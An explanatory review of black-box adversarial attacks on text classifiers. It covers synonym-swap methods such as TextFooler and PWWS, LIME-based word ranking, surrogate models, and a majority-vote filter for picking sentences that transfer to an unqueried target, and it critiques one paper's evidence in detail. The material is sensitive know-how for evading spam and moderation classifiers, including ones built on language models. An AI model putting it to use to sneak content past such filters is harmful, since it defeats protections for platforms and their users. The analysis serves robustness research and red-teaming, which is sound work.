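# Attacking text classifiers through several surrogate models: choosing adversarial sentences by how many surrogates they fool

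## Background: attacking a classifier that cannot be queried

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. Mail providers use classifiers to catch spam, and websites use them to moderate comments. Researchers most often study sentiment classifiers, which mark a review as positive or negative. An adversarial attack changes a text slightly so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, while a human reader would still put it in the right one. Most published attacks on text work by trial and error: the attacker submits one altered version after another and watches how the classifier's output changes. An attacker who cannot see the output has to test altered versions on something else. One way is to try altered sentences on several substitute classifiers and send the real one only the sentences that fool at least half of the substitutes.

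### What a classifier returns, and what fools it

A classifier computes a score for each label a text could receive, then answers with the highest-scoring label. The scores are usually probabilities that add up to one. A sentiment classifier might give a review 0.97 for "positive" and 0.03 for "negative", and so answer "positive". The operator decides whether outsiders see the scores or only the answer, and much of what an attacker can do depends on that choice.

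Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, took a film review that opens "Ah man this movie was funny as hell, yet strange". Their classifier labelled it positive with 96.72% confidence. When they replaced only "funny" with "laughable", it labelled the review negative with 74.78% confidence. A person reading the whole review would still call it positive, because the writer goes on to recommend the film highly. The swap is a little unfair, though, because "laughable" can be an insult as well as a synonym of "funny".

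An altered sentence is a valid adversarial sentence only if people would still give it the original label. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, also require the sentence to keep its meaning and read as natural, grammatical language. These conditions are harder to meet in text than in images. An attacker can shift the colour of every pixel too slightly for the eye to detect, but any change to a word is visible, so the attacker has to find edits that readers won't mind.

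### How much the attacker can see

The target, which many papers call the "victim", is the classifier an attacker wants to mislead. *Learning to Attack* (2020) sorts text attacks into four classes by how much access to the target they require.

With full access, the attacker holds the model itself and can compute its gradients, which measure how the score would respond to a small change in any part of the input. Operators of real services rarely allow this. With score access, the attacker submits texts and receives the score for each label. Even a failed attempt is then informative, because a fall from 0.97 to 0.80 means the change helped. With label access, the attacker sees only the final answer and cannot distinguish a change that nearly worked from one that did nothing. With no access, the attacker still sends the finished sentence to the target but cannot use the target to improve it.

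NIST (2025), the American standards institute, and *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divide the field into much the same levels but give them different names.

| What the attacker gets from the target | *Learning to Attack* | NIST | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | gradient-based | white-box | white-box |
| Scores for submitted texts | score-based | score-based | soft-label |
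| Labels for submitted texts | decision-based | decision-based | hard-label |
| Nothing | blind | transfer | transfer-based |

*Learning to Attack* says that attacks in the two middle rows normally take thousands of queries, which is about right for long documents but too high for short ones. Jin and colleagues needed 166 queries on average to attack one model on single-sentence film reviews, 1,134 on full-length reviews and 4,403 on news articles of about 885 words. Even 166 near-identical submissions are easy to notice, and an operator can stop them by limiting or monitoring queries.

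"Black-box" usually covers the last three rows together, so a paper can call its attack black-box even if it depends on hundreds of answers from the target. "Grey-box" is even less precise. NIST uses it for anything between full knowledge and almost none, including an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, one who has the weights but not the training data, and one who has data distributed like the training data. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, use the word for an attack that requires no knowledge of the target. The same paper describes an earlier "grey-box" attack by IBM researchers that assumes complete access to the target during training. These uses seem to differ so much because "grey" doesn't specify what the attacker knows, and Chiramal and Soh apply it because the attacker can freely inspect the substitute models.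 It is safer to check what the attacker receives from the target than to rely on either label.

### Synonym substitution

The standard way to write an adversarial sentence is to swap a few words for synonyms. The attacker ranks the words by their effect on the classifier's score, then replaces them from the top down until the label changes.

A classifier might give the invented review "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" a score of 0.90 for "positive". If deleting "wonderful" lowers the score to 0.35, the importance of "wonderful" is the difference, 0.55. If deleting "plot" instead lowers the score to 0.88, the importance of "plot" is 0.02. An attacker who wants to change one word would therefore start with "wonderful".

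TextFooler, the method of Jin and colleagues, ranks words by this kind of deletion and skips function words such as "the" and "when". For each important word, it gathers up to 50 synonyms, the words whose numerical representations are closest to the original's. It discards any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate model that compares sentences. If any remaining synonyms flip the label, TextFooler picks the one among them that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the synonym that lowers the score most and moves to the next word.

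The ranking accounts for much of the attack's effect. When Jin and colleagues used it to choose which words to change, the accuracy of their strongest model on short film reviews fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they changed the same share of words but chose them at random, it fell only to 68.3%.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, is the method of Ren and colleagues. It takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English, and it also swaps names of people and places for other names of the same type. For every word it finds the synonym that causes the largest drop in the score of the correct label. It separately measures the word's saliency, which is the drop when an "unknown word" marker stands in the word's place. The order of replacement then follows

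priority of a word = (weight from its saliency) × (largest drop that a synonym achieves),

where the weights come from a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights with a sum of one. The product matters because an important word may have no useful synonym. Suppose three words have saliencies of 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and their best synonyms lower the score by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.02. The weights are about 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28, the priorities about 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and PWWS replaces the second word first. The weights are fairly flat, as they must be when saliencies are differences between probabilities, so the synonym's effect mostly decides the order. On full-length film reviews PWWS cut one classifier's accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00% by replacing 3.38% of the words.

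At every step, both methods need the scores of the model they attack, but not its gradients. PWWS's formulas contain only label probabilities, although Chiramal and Soh write that it needs gradients. Either method can therefore run on any model whose scores the attacker can read, but not on a target that returns nothing.

### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker who cannot query the target can instead attack a surrogate, which is a classifier that the attacker controls and uses as a stand-in for the target. The attacker can query the surrogate without limit, write altered sentences against it, and hope that they also mislead the target. An adversarial sentence made with one model transfers if it succeeds on another. Altered sentences that the attacker has not yet tried on the target are called candidates.

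An attacker can get surrogates in three ways. The easiest is to download them from a public repository. Chiramal and Soh took theirs from Hugging Face, where they counted more than 474 models trained on a single collection of film reviews. Attackers can also train their own models on data similar to the target's, though such data may not be available. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) envisage this scenario in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. The third way is to submit many texts to the target and train a model to reproduce its answers. NIST describes this method alongside work that trains several substitutes without querying the target. Copying the target's answers requires queries, so an attacker who cannot make any must download surrogates or train them on other data.

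Transfer from a single surrogate can be weak. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter full-length film reviews to fool one model, then tested the altered reviews on other models. A simpler convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, a large pre-trained model, compared with 89.2% of unaltered reviews. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the convolutional network, compared with 90.9% of unaltered reviews. An attacker therefore has reason to look for a way to predict which candidates will transfer, and testing them on several surrogates can help.

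### Counting successes

Papers often report two rates, which have different denominators. The transfer rate is the share of sentences fooling the source model that also fool another given model. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack produces an error.

Suppose an attacker starts with 100 reviews that both the surrogate and the target classify correctly. The attack finds a sentence that fools the surrogate for 80 of them. The attacker sends those 80 to the target, and 20 fool it. The attack success rate is 80% on the surrogate (80 out of 100) and 20% on the target (20 out of 100). These rates are easy to confuse with the transfer rate, which is 25% (20 out of 80).

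Published definitions of attack success rate don't always make the denominator clear. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) defines the rate as wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which would give 25% here if only the 80 sentences count. Jin and colleagues define it in the same words, but their figures fit the other denominator. They report 97.8% for an attack that cut accuracy on one dataset from 96.0% to 2.1%, a drop of 93.9 points, and 93.9 divided by 96.0 is 97.8%. Many papers give only the accuracy after the attack, which mixes the attack's successes with mistakes the model would have made anyway.

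The number of tries affects the success rate more than the denominator does. Suppose an attacker prepares ten candidates for each of the 100 reviews, and 200 of the 1,000 candidates would fool the target. An attacker who sends one randomly chosen candidate per review can expect to succeed on 20 reviews. Sending all ten, and counting a review as a success if any of them works, can raise the rate without making the sentences any better. If the 200 good candidates all belong to the same 20 reviews, the rate is still 20%. If each review has exactly two of them, the rate is 100%. If every candidate has an independent 20% chance of working, the expected rate is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

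A success rate means almost nothing without its query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may submit to the target for each original sentence. Liu and colleagues score their attack by the any-of-ten rule, and give the score-based and label-based attacks in their comparison 100 queries each. The any-of-ten rule is a reasonable measure for an attacker who can post ten versions of a spam message and needs one to get through, but it is much less informative for an attacker with a single submission.

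### The usual models and datasets

Experiments in this field often use the same few kinds of classifier. A convolutional neural network (CNN) detects informative patterns in short runs of adjacent words, typically three to five. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the words in order and updates a summary as it goes; a bidirectional LSTM does this from both ends. BERT is a transformer, a network that relates every word in a text to every other. Its developers trained it on a large body of general text, and users then adapt it to a particular task. The basic version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. RoBERTa is a version of BERT with more training on more text, ALBERT has fewer parameters because it reuses the same weights in every layer, and DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

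The datasets are also few:

- MR consists of single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, about 20 words long on average.
- IMDB has 50,000 full-length film reviews with the same two labels and an average of about 215 words.
- Yelp contains customer reviews of about 152 words, negative if the customer gave one or two stars and positive for four or five.
- AG News holds short news items of about 43 words under four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.

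Three of the four are sentiment tasks with two labels, so any error gives the opposite label. Text length also matters, because attackers and their critics tend to report the amount of change as a percentage of words. Ten percent is two words in an average MR sentence and more than twenty in an average IMDB review.

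## The majority filter step by step, and its published demonstration

Chiramal and Soh propose a framework that writes candidates by changing as few words as possible, tests them on several surrogates, and sends the target only those that fool at least half of the surrogates. This threshold is the majority filter, and a candidate that passes it is a survivor.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run LIME on the original text. LIME is a program that estimates how much each word contributes to a classifier's answer.
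2. Take the word with the largest contribution and look up its synonyms in WordNet.
3. Write one candidate for each synonym, leaving the rest of the text alone.
4. Run every candidate on all N surrogates and count how many surrogates change their label.
5. Send the target the candidates that fooled at least ⌈N/2⌉ surrogates. The brackets mean "rounded up".
6. If no single replacement works, replace more words.

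The attacker needs to know the target's task and labels, but nothing about its architecture or weights. In one sentence, Chiramal and Soh write that they test each altered sentence "against the target model", which would require the queries that the framework is meant to avoid. But they later describe surrogates as a check before the attacker applies anything to the target, so "target" in that sentence probably means whichever surrogate is under attack at the time.

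They also don't fully specify step 6. The attacker could make a second replacement in the best candidate so far, or try every pair of replacements. With 12 synonyms for each of two words, the first option adds 12 candidates and the second adds 144. All of their successful examples change one word, so the examples don't show which option they used.

### Ranking the words with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME to help people decide whether to trust a classifier. In one of their examples, a classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. An explanation that shows a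 developer what to repair also shows an attacker which word to change.

LIME treats the classifier as a sealed box. It deletes words at random, records how the score moves, and fits a simple formula to the results. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out the default version in detail. For a text with d distinct words, LIME draws a number s between 1 and d, picks s words at random, and removes every occurrence of them. It does this 5,000 times and collects the classifier's score for each shortened text. Texts that have lost few words count for more, according to

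weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2ν²)),

where ν, the bandwidth, is 0.25 by default. LIME then looks for one number per word, so that adding up the numbers of the words still present (plus a constant) comes as close as possible to the classifier's score. It minimises the weighted sum of squared errors, with a small penalty on large numbers. The number for each word is its contribution. Papers on LIME often call this little formula a "surrogate model", but it has nothing to do with surrogates in the sense of stand-ins for the target.

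Chiramal and Soh's main example is the text "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." It has seven distinct words, because "of" occurs twice. A version missing one of the seven gets a weight of 0.96, a version missing three gets 0.62, and a version missing six gets 0.05. Only 127 different shortened versions exist, so most of the 5,000 samples are repeats. The LIME output that Chiramal and Soh print ranks "poor" and "possibility" as the words most worth changing.

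Deleting words in combination can reveal effects that deleting them one at a time does not. Suppose a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and the score for "negative" is 0.9 if either word is present and 0.3 if both are missing. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the score, so one-at-a-time deletion gives both words an importance of zero. LIME also samples texts that lack both. If all four combinations counted equally, each word would receive a contribution of 0.3.

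In practice, LIME's advantage over deletion seems to be small. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced deletion with LIME in an attack that could read the classifier's scores. The two methods had almost the same success rate on each of the three classifiers tested, and deletion changed slightly fewer words (16.3% against 17.4% on BERT). LIME was more useful when the attacker could see only labels, because deleting one word rarely changes a label. In that setting, ordering the words by LIME instead of at random raised the success rate against BERT on short film reviews from 30.1% to 39.3%. But an attacker can always read the scores of surrogates that run on the attacker's own computer, so TextFooler's deletion method would work about as well here. For this eight-word text, it needs eight extra runs of the classifier, while default LIME needs 5,000. Chiramal and Soh chose LIME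 to avoid the gradients that they believed PWWS requires.

LIME's rankings can also be fragile. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to set the bandwidth, and in one of their experiments the contribution of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports that small edits to a text can change the ranking. In one tweet, an edit moved "thinking" from fifth place to first. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) cautions that the design of an earlier experiment may have made LIME look less stable than it is. The order hardly matters for a seven-word text, because the attacker can try synonyms for every word, but it matters more for a 200-word review.

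### From a word to twelve candidates

WordNet groups words by sense, so a word with several senses belongs to several groups. In Open English WordNet, a current edition, the adjective "poor" belongs to five. One group means "deserving or inciting pity" and includes "hapless", "miserable" and "piteous". Another means "of insufficient quantity to meet a need" and includes "inadequate" and "short". The sense that best fits "poor stability" is that of lacking quality, and its group contains only "poor".

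A program that looks up "poor" without checking the sense collects words from all of these groups, and Chiramal and Soh's program evidently did. They report 12 candidates and print eight, which replace "Poor" with "inadequate", "pitiable", "poor", "piteous", "miserable", "hapless", "misfortunate" and "short". Older WordNet data, such as CSC's *WordNet*, can account for the total. In those data, the insufficiency group has only "inadequate" and "short" beside "poor". Adding the eight other words for "deserving pity", the noun "poor people" and "poor" itself gives 12. If the list arose this way, the four unprinted candidates are "pathetic", "pitiful", "wretched" and "poor people".

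The candidate "poor" differs from the original only in its lowercase p. Chiramal and Soh accept such changes, and give "Average" to "average" as an example of a subtle replacement. According to their appendix, "poor" fooled one surrogate. Either that classifier is extremely sensitive to capitals, or it had already labelled the original text positive and the replacement did not change the label. Running the original through every surrogate first would show which, and a count of successes is hard to interpret without this check.

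### Half is not always a majority

The threshold ⌈N/2⌉ is a majority only when N is odd.

| Surrogates (N) | Successes needed to pass the filter | Successes needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |

With two surrogates, a candidate passes if it fools either one, so the filter doesn't require them to agree. With four, fooling two is enough.

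Adding a fourth surrogate makes the filter looser because the requirement stays at two. A candidate that fooled two of three surrogates still passes whatever the fourth does, and one that fooled only one of three can now pass by fooling the fourth. The filter becomes stricter again at five, when the requirement rises to three. An attacker who wants each added surrogate to make the test harder should use a true majority, or keep N odd and add surrogates in pairs.

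Chiramal and Soh say they found the threshold effective in "empirical testing", but they report no results for any other threshold. The filter also doesn't take confidence into account. With two labels, a surrogate's prediction changes once the score for the wrong label passes 50%, so a score of 50.3% counts as much as one of 99%.

### How the surrogates responded

Chiramal and Soh tested the 12 candidates on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Funnel, a transformer that shortens its internal representation of the text from layer to layer. They then tried three of the candidates on BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, a transformer trained to detect words that another network had swapped into a text. All the models were the smaller "base" size. The table shows these results with those of the later transfer test of one candidate, "short stability". The last row of the table is XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual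 relative of RoBERTa.

| Classifier | Share of the 12 candidates that fooled it | Average confidence in the wrong label | Confidence in the wrong label for "short stability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91% | 81% | 74.8% |
| Funnel | 33.3% | 63.4% | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa | 8.3% | 91% | 91.4% |
| DistilBERT | none | – | not fooled |
| ELECTRA | not reported | – | 50.8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | not reported | – | 50.2% |

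Of the candidate sentences, 11 fooled BERT, four fooled Funnel and one fooled RoBERTa. BERT seems to have based its original negative label almost entirely on the word "Poor", since "bankruptcy" and "lack" did little to keep the label negative once that word was gone. This may be because the example doesn't resemble the dataset. Chiramal and Soh name the IMDB film reviews as their dataset, but the example reads like a note on a risky borrower. Film reviews often use "poor" in complaints, so a classifier trained on them would learn that the word is negative, but it would learn little about bankruptcy.

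The three candidates that Chiramal and Soh tried on BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA all passed the filter with two successes out of three:

- "hapless stability" fooled BERT with 89.7% confidence and ELECTRA with 52.7%.
- "short stability" fooled BERT with 74.8% and ELECTRA with 50.8%.
- "inadequate stability" fooled BERT with 80.1% and ELECTRA with 50.3%.

None of them fooled DistilBERT. The threshold is fooling at least two models, although the paper's text gives the total as four and its results cover three.

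The outcome depended on ELECTRA, because BERT changed its label for nearly every candidate and DistilBERT for none. ELECTRA's score was never more than 2.7 points past the decision threshold. If Chiramal and Soh had required 55% confidence to count a surrogate as fooled, all three candidates would have failed the filter.

The appendix complicates things further. For each of the eight printed candidates it gives the number of surrogates fooled: four for "short", three each for "miserable" and "misfortunate", two each for "hapless" and "piteous", and one each for "inadequate", "pitiable" and "poor". These counts don't match either set of surrogates:

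- On BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and Funnel, all 12 candidates together had 16 successes (11 + 1 + 0 + 4). The eight in the appendix already add up to 17. "Short" can't have fooled all four, because nothing fooled DistilBERT.
- On BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, no candidate can score four. "Inadequate" fooled BERT and ELECTRA, so it should have two successes and not one.

A set made up of BERT, RoBERTa, Funnel and XLM-RoBERTa would fit every published figure. Chiramal and Soh never describe such a set, and the counts may contain errors or come from other versions of the models. But if the appendix used this set, three of its four models were the targets in the transfer test.

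### The transfer test

For the transfer test, Chiramal and Soh took one of the candidates that passed the filter, "short stability", and tested it on XLM-RoBERTa, RoBERTa and Funnel. All three models had labelled the original text negative with about 90% confidence, but they labelled the altered text positive, XLM-RoBERTa with only 50.2% confidence.

The attack succeeded three times out of three. Chiramal and Soh add that these targets "were not part of the surrogates testing", which is true of the set that contained ELECTRA. But RoBERTa and Funnel had already been tested on the 12 candidates, where the paper lists them as surrogates, so they weren't held-out targets, meaning ones that play no part in making or selecting the candidates. The earlier results had already shown that exactly one of the 12 sentences fooled RoBERTa, with an average confidence of 91%. Since "short stability" later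 fooled RoBERTa with 91.4%, the two results are very probably the same event reported twice.

If Chiramal and Soh used the same RoBERTa both times, "hapless stability" and "inadequate stability" passed the filter and then failed on RoBERTa, so the transfer rate to that model was at most one in three. This is better than the rate for all the candidates together, one in 12, and the difference is the closest the paper comes to comparing survivors with rejected candidates, but it's very weak evidence. If three of the 12 are survivors and the filter is worthless, the one sentence that fools RoBERTa will still be among the survivors a quarter of the time. The appendix counts suggest that there may have been five or more survivors, which would make a chance success even more likely.

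Chiramal and Soh don't explain why they picked "short" from the survivors. "Hapless" fooled both BERT and ELECTRA with the highest confidence of the three, so an attacker who had only one submission and chose by the surrogates' scores would have sent "hapless" and failed against RoBERTa.

The choice of target matters just as much. Every candidate failed against DistilBERT, including those that had fooled most of the other models. Chiramal and Soh write at one point that testing on surrogates "ensures" transfer, but their DistilBERT results contradict this. They attribute transfer to attention, the mechanism by which transformers relate words to one another, but they tested no models without attention for comparison. DistilBERT also uses attention and was trained to imitate BERT, so their explanation implies that it should have been among the easiest models to fool with sentences that fool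 BERT.

### Single examples and success rates

The paper presents three further successes against models that it doesn't name. In one, the phrase "inadequate stability" moved a classifier from 98.6% negative to 80.1% positive. BERT's confidence for the same sentence in the surrogate test was also 80.1%, so the target may have been BERT. In a note on a loan applicant, replacing "poor credit history" with "short credit history" moved the classification from 96.2% negative to 98.2% positive, although the two phrases mean different things. In a film review, replacing "bore all the rest" with "yield all the rest" moved the classification from 99.9% negative to 74.3% positive.

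Chiramal and Soh also ran PWWS on the bankruptcy text. It changed three words to produce "theory of bankruptcy. want of sureness. Poor stability.", while their own method needed to change only one. This is some evidence for their candidates, but it is only one text, and PWWS stopped once it had fooled a single classifier. Other texts might favour PWWS.

These examples don't establish a success rate, because the paper doesn't state how many texts Chiramal and Soh tried. The printed successes could be typical or the best of a large number. Studies that ran related attacks over whole datasets found that most attempts failed. In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) ranked words with SHAP, another explanation method, swapped the important ones for synonyms from a wordnet, and discarded replacements that differed too much from the original. On the 6,840 news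 items of their AG News test set, the attack changed a correct answer 2.27% of the time for BERT and 7.65% for GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model. Zhu and colleagues used LIME on single-sentence film reviews and reached 29.2% against BERT, with 100 queries per review and no more than a tenth of the words changed.

The two rates are far apart because the rules differ. Gniewkowski and colleagues accepted a candidate only if a sentence-comparison model scored it at least 95% similar to the original, and they built one word ranking from a separate sample of 100 items instead of ranking the words of each text separately. Both teams also attacked their models directly, which should be easier than attacking a model that returns nothing. Together, the rates make it unlikely that the majority filter would succeed on anything close to three out of three targets across a whole dataset, though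 neither rate predicts how often it would succeed.

### Whether more surrogates help

Chiramal and Soh claim that the transfer rate "dramatically improves when scaling up to more surrogates". It is reasonable to expect some improvement, because a sentence that fools several different models may exploit a weakness they share with the target. But Chiramal and Soh never test the claim by varying the number of surrogates. Testing it would require filtering the same candidates with one, three and five surrogates, then comparing how often the selected sentences fool targets that were not used in the selection.

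Chiramal and Soh's figures allow a rough reconstruction, again assuming the same RoBERTa throughout. With BERT as the only surrogate, 11 candidates pass and at most one of them fools RoBERTa, a transfer rate of at most 9%. With BERT, DistilBERT and ELECTRA, the three reported survivors include that one sentence, and the rate is 33%. This looks like the improvement they describe, but ELECTRA alone would have selected almost the same sentences, differing at most on the single candidate that failed to fool BERT. The gain came from adding one surrogate harder to fool than BERT, and an attacker could have got nearly all of it by replacing BERT with ELECTRA and keeping N at one.

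Adding Funnel as a fourth surrogate would not have raised the transfer rate to RoBERTa any further. The threshold would have stayed at two, so every sentence that passed the filter before would still have passed, along with any candidate that fooled both BERT and Funnel. None of the added sentences could have fooled RoBERTa, because the only sentence that did had already passed.

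## Why agreement among surrogates can predict success

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, proposed that an image that fools several models is more likely to fool another model as well. The majority filter applies the same idea to sentences. It should work if three things are true:

- Many models share some weaknesses, and each model also has quirks of its own.
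- The surrogates have the shared weaknesses, but their quirks differ.
- The target has the shared weaknesses too.

A candidate sentence that fools one surrogate may exploit a weakness that other models share or one specific to that surrogate. If it fools three surrogates, it probably exploits a weakness they share, because fooling each one through a different, unrelated weakness would be a coincidence.

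Liu, Chen and colleagues took 100 photographs that five image classifiers all labelled correctly. They set one classifier aside, altered the photographs to fool the averaged output of the other four, and repeated this for each of the five. The classifier set aside labelled at most 6% of the altered images correctly. When they altered the photographs to fool a single classifier, each of the others labelled between 5% and 39% correctly, even though the alterations were larger. Four surrogates weren't always better than one, since GoogLeNet labelled 5% of the images correctly whether they were altered to fool the other four classifiers or only VGG-16, one of those four.

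This attack used a combined score, so it doesn't show whether votes can pick the better images out of a finished batch. The classifiers also chose among 1,000 labels, which makes it easy to cause some error. When Liu, Chen and colleagues wanted one particular wrong label, the held-out classifier gave that label for only 11% to 46% of the images. A sentiment classifier has only one wrong label to give, so neither set of rates predicts what would happen with text.

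### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of candidates exploit a shared weakness, and each of these has a 0.7 chance of fooling any given model. The other 90% have a 0.1 chance. Within each group, whether a candidate fools one model has no bearing on whether it fools the next. A candidate chosen at random then fools the target with probability

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16.

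Now add one surrogate and keep only the candidates that fool it. These are 16% of the total, and 7% of the total (0.1 × 0.7) both fool it and exploit a shared weakness. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a survivor exploits a shared weakness is 0.07 / 0.16, or about 0.44. Its chance of fooling the target is therefore

0.44 × 0.7 + 0.56 × 0.1 ≈ 0.36.

With three surrogates, a candidate that exploits a shared weakness fools at least two of them with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784. For any other candidate, the probability is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

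| Filter | Candidates that pass | Survivors that exploit a shared weakness | Chance that a survivor fools the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 16% |
| One surrogate | 16% | 44% | 36% |
| At least two of three | 10.4% | 76% | 55% |
| Three of three | 3.5% | 97% | 68% |

Requiring a candidate to fool more surrogates leaves fewer candidates, but a larger share of them fool the target. Out of 1,000 candidates, 160 fool a single surrogate, and 58 of those fool the target. Requiring two of three surrogates leaves 104 candidates, of which 57 fool the target, so there are far fewer failures and almost as many successes. Requiring all three leaves 35 candidates, of which only 24 fool the target.

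This matters when a text has few candidates, such as the 12 that Chiramal and Soh had for their bankruptcy text. With 12 independent candidates, the three-of-three filter would leave nothing to send 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the two-of-three filter. An attacker who submits one random candidate that passes the filter, and gives up if none does, would succeed on 24% of texts with the stricter filter and 40% with the looser one. Sending the candidate that fools the most surrogates avoids this problem because there is always a candidate to send.

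In this example, adding more surrogates can't raise the success rate above 70%, because even a perfect filter would leave only candidates that exploit a shared weakness, and the target resists 30% of those. When three surrogates are all fooled, the success rate is already within two percentage points of that limit. Votes also can't distinguish a candidate that exploits a shared weakness from one that changes the sentence's meaning, in which case every model would be right to change its answer.

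The example also shows the problem with even values of N. With one surrogate, a sentence that passes the majority filter has a 36% chance of fooling the target. The chance is 31% with two, 55% with three, 50% with four and 65% with five.

### Where shared weaknesses could come from

One explanation is that models trained on similar data learn the same misleading associations between words and labels. *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021) gives the example of "definitely", which may by chance appear more often in positive reviews. If "certainly" has no such association, replacing "certainly" with "definitely" can push the classifier towards "positive" without changing what the review means.

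Such accidents are unlikely for any one word, but a large vocabulary will contain many of them. Suppose 10,000 neutral words each appear in 20 reviews, and each review is equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that at least 15 of a word's 20 reviews are positive is about 2%, so roughly 200 neutral words will look positive and another 200 will look negative. Any model that learns from word counts in those reviews can learn the same false associations.

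Other associations recur across samples. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020), a sentiment classifier associated "spielberg" and "animated" with positive reviews, along with "enjoyable" and "masterpiece". The association with "spielberg" might well appear in a second collection of film reviews too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues more generally, for images, that some patterns really help to predict the label but are easy to disturb, and that models trained on separate samples from the same source learn them.

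Surrogates trained on the target's own training data can share both its lasting associations and the accidental ones specific to that data, while surrogates trained on other data share only the lasting ones. If several surrogates are all trained on one dataset that wasn't used to train the target, their agreement predicts success less well than it seems to, because they could be agreeing on accidental associations that the target doesn't share.

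Experiments on text give some direct evidence for this explanation. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) studied triggers, which are words that cause errors when added to many different inputs. For models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, the triggers were mostly words that the training data associated strongly with the wrong label. An attacker could find similar words by counting, without running any model. Putting "tv" in front of sentences that did follow cut one model's accuracy on them to 1.45%, and "naked" cut it to 3.77%. *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection* (2022) also chose words by counting, to hide unfair clauses in terms of service from a classifier. These words worked, though less well than triggers optimised against the model.

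Word counts reflect the data rather than any particular model's quirks, so these results fit the idea that many models share a weakness. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) found that triggers can also carry over to a different architecture and to a model trained on other film reviews. But a trigger is inserted text that may make no sense in context. Synonym replacements have to rely on much weaker associations, because a word that strongly suggests the other label is rarely a synonym of the word it replaces.

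The other explanation is geometric and concerns a classifier's decision boundary, which separates the inputs that get one label from those that get another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that the boundaries of two models were on average closer to each other than inputs were to either boundary. If an image is ten units from the surrogate's boundary and the target's boundary lies two units beyond it, an attacker who moves the image twelve units or more in that direction fools both models.

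Liu, Chen and colleagues plotted the boundaries of their five classifiers around one photograph of an anemone fish and found that the boundaries lined up well. Yet the directions in which a small change would most affect each classifier were almost at right angles to one another. This is possible because an image can be changed in a huge number of directions, and a long enough step in one classifier's most sensitive direction can still cross another's boundary. They also found a small hole inside VGG-16's correct region, where only that classifier would be wrong. An attack that stopped in the hole would fool VGG-16 without transferring, and a second surrogate can expose this. These findings come from only one photograph, so they may not hold for others.

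The geometric account is much less useful for words. An attacker can move an image slightly further to cross a second boundary, but replacing "poor" with "inadequate" is a discrete change that can't be extended slightly. Each model also converts words into its own numerical representation, so a distance measured in one model doesn't apply in another. The closest equivalent to moving further is to prefer candidates that the surrogates get wrong with high confidence. Chiramal and Soh's results don't support this, since the survivor with the highest confidence very probably failed against RoBERTa.

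### Surrogates that resemble one another

If the three surrogates in the worked example are copies of one model, any sentence that fools one fools all three. The two-of-three and three-of-three filters then pass the same 16% of candidates as a single surrogate, and the chance that a candidate that passes also fools the target falls back to 36%.

If two of the three surrogates are copies of the same model, they alone decide which candidates pass the two-of-three filter. A candidate that fools both copies passes whatever the third surrogate does, and one that fools neither is rejected because it can get at most one vote. Requiring all three votes would give the third surrogate some influence, with a success rate of 61%.

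Image attacks show a similar pattern. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested more than a hundred attacks under common settings. The table gives the share of images that fooled each of four transformers the attacker had not used as surrogates.

| Surrogates | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
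| Randomly disturbed copies of a network | 18.2% | 29.3% | 41.5% | 9.9% |
| Four different convolutional networks | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |

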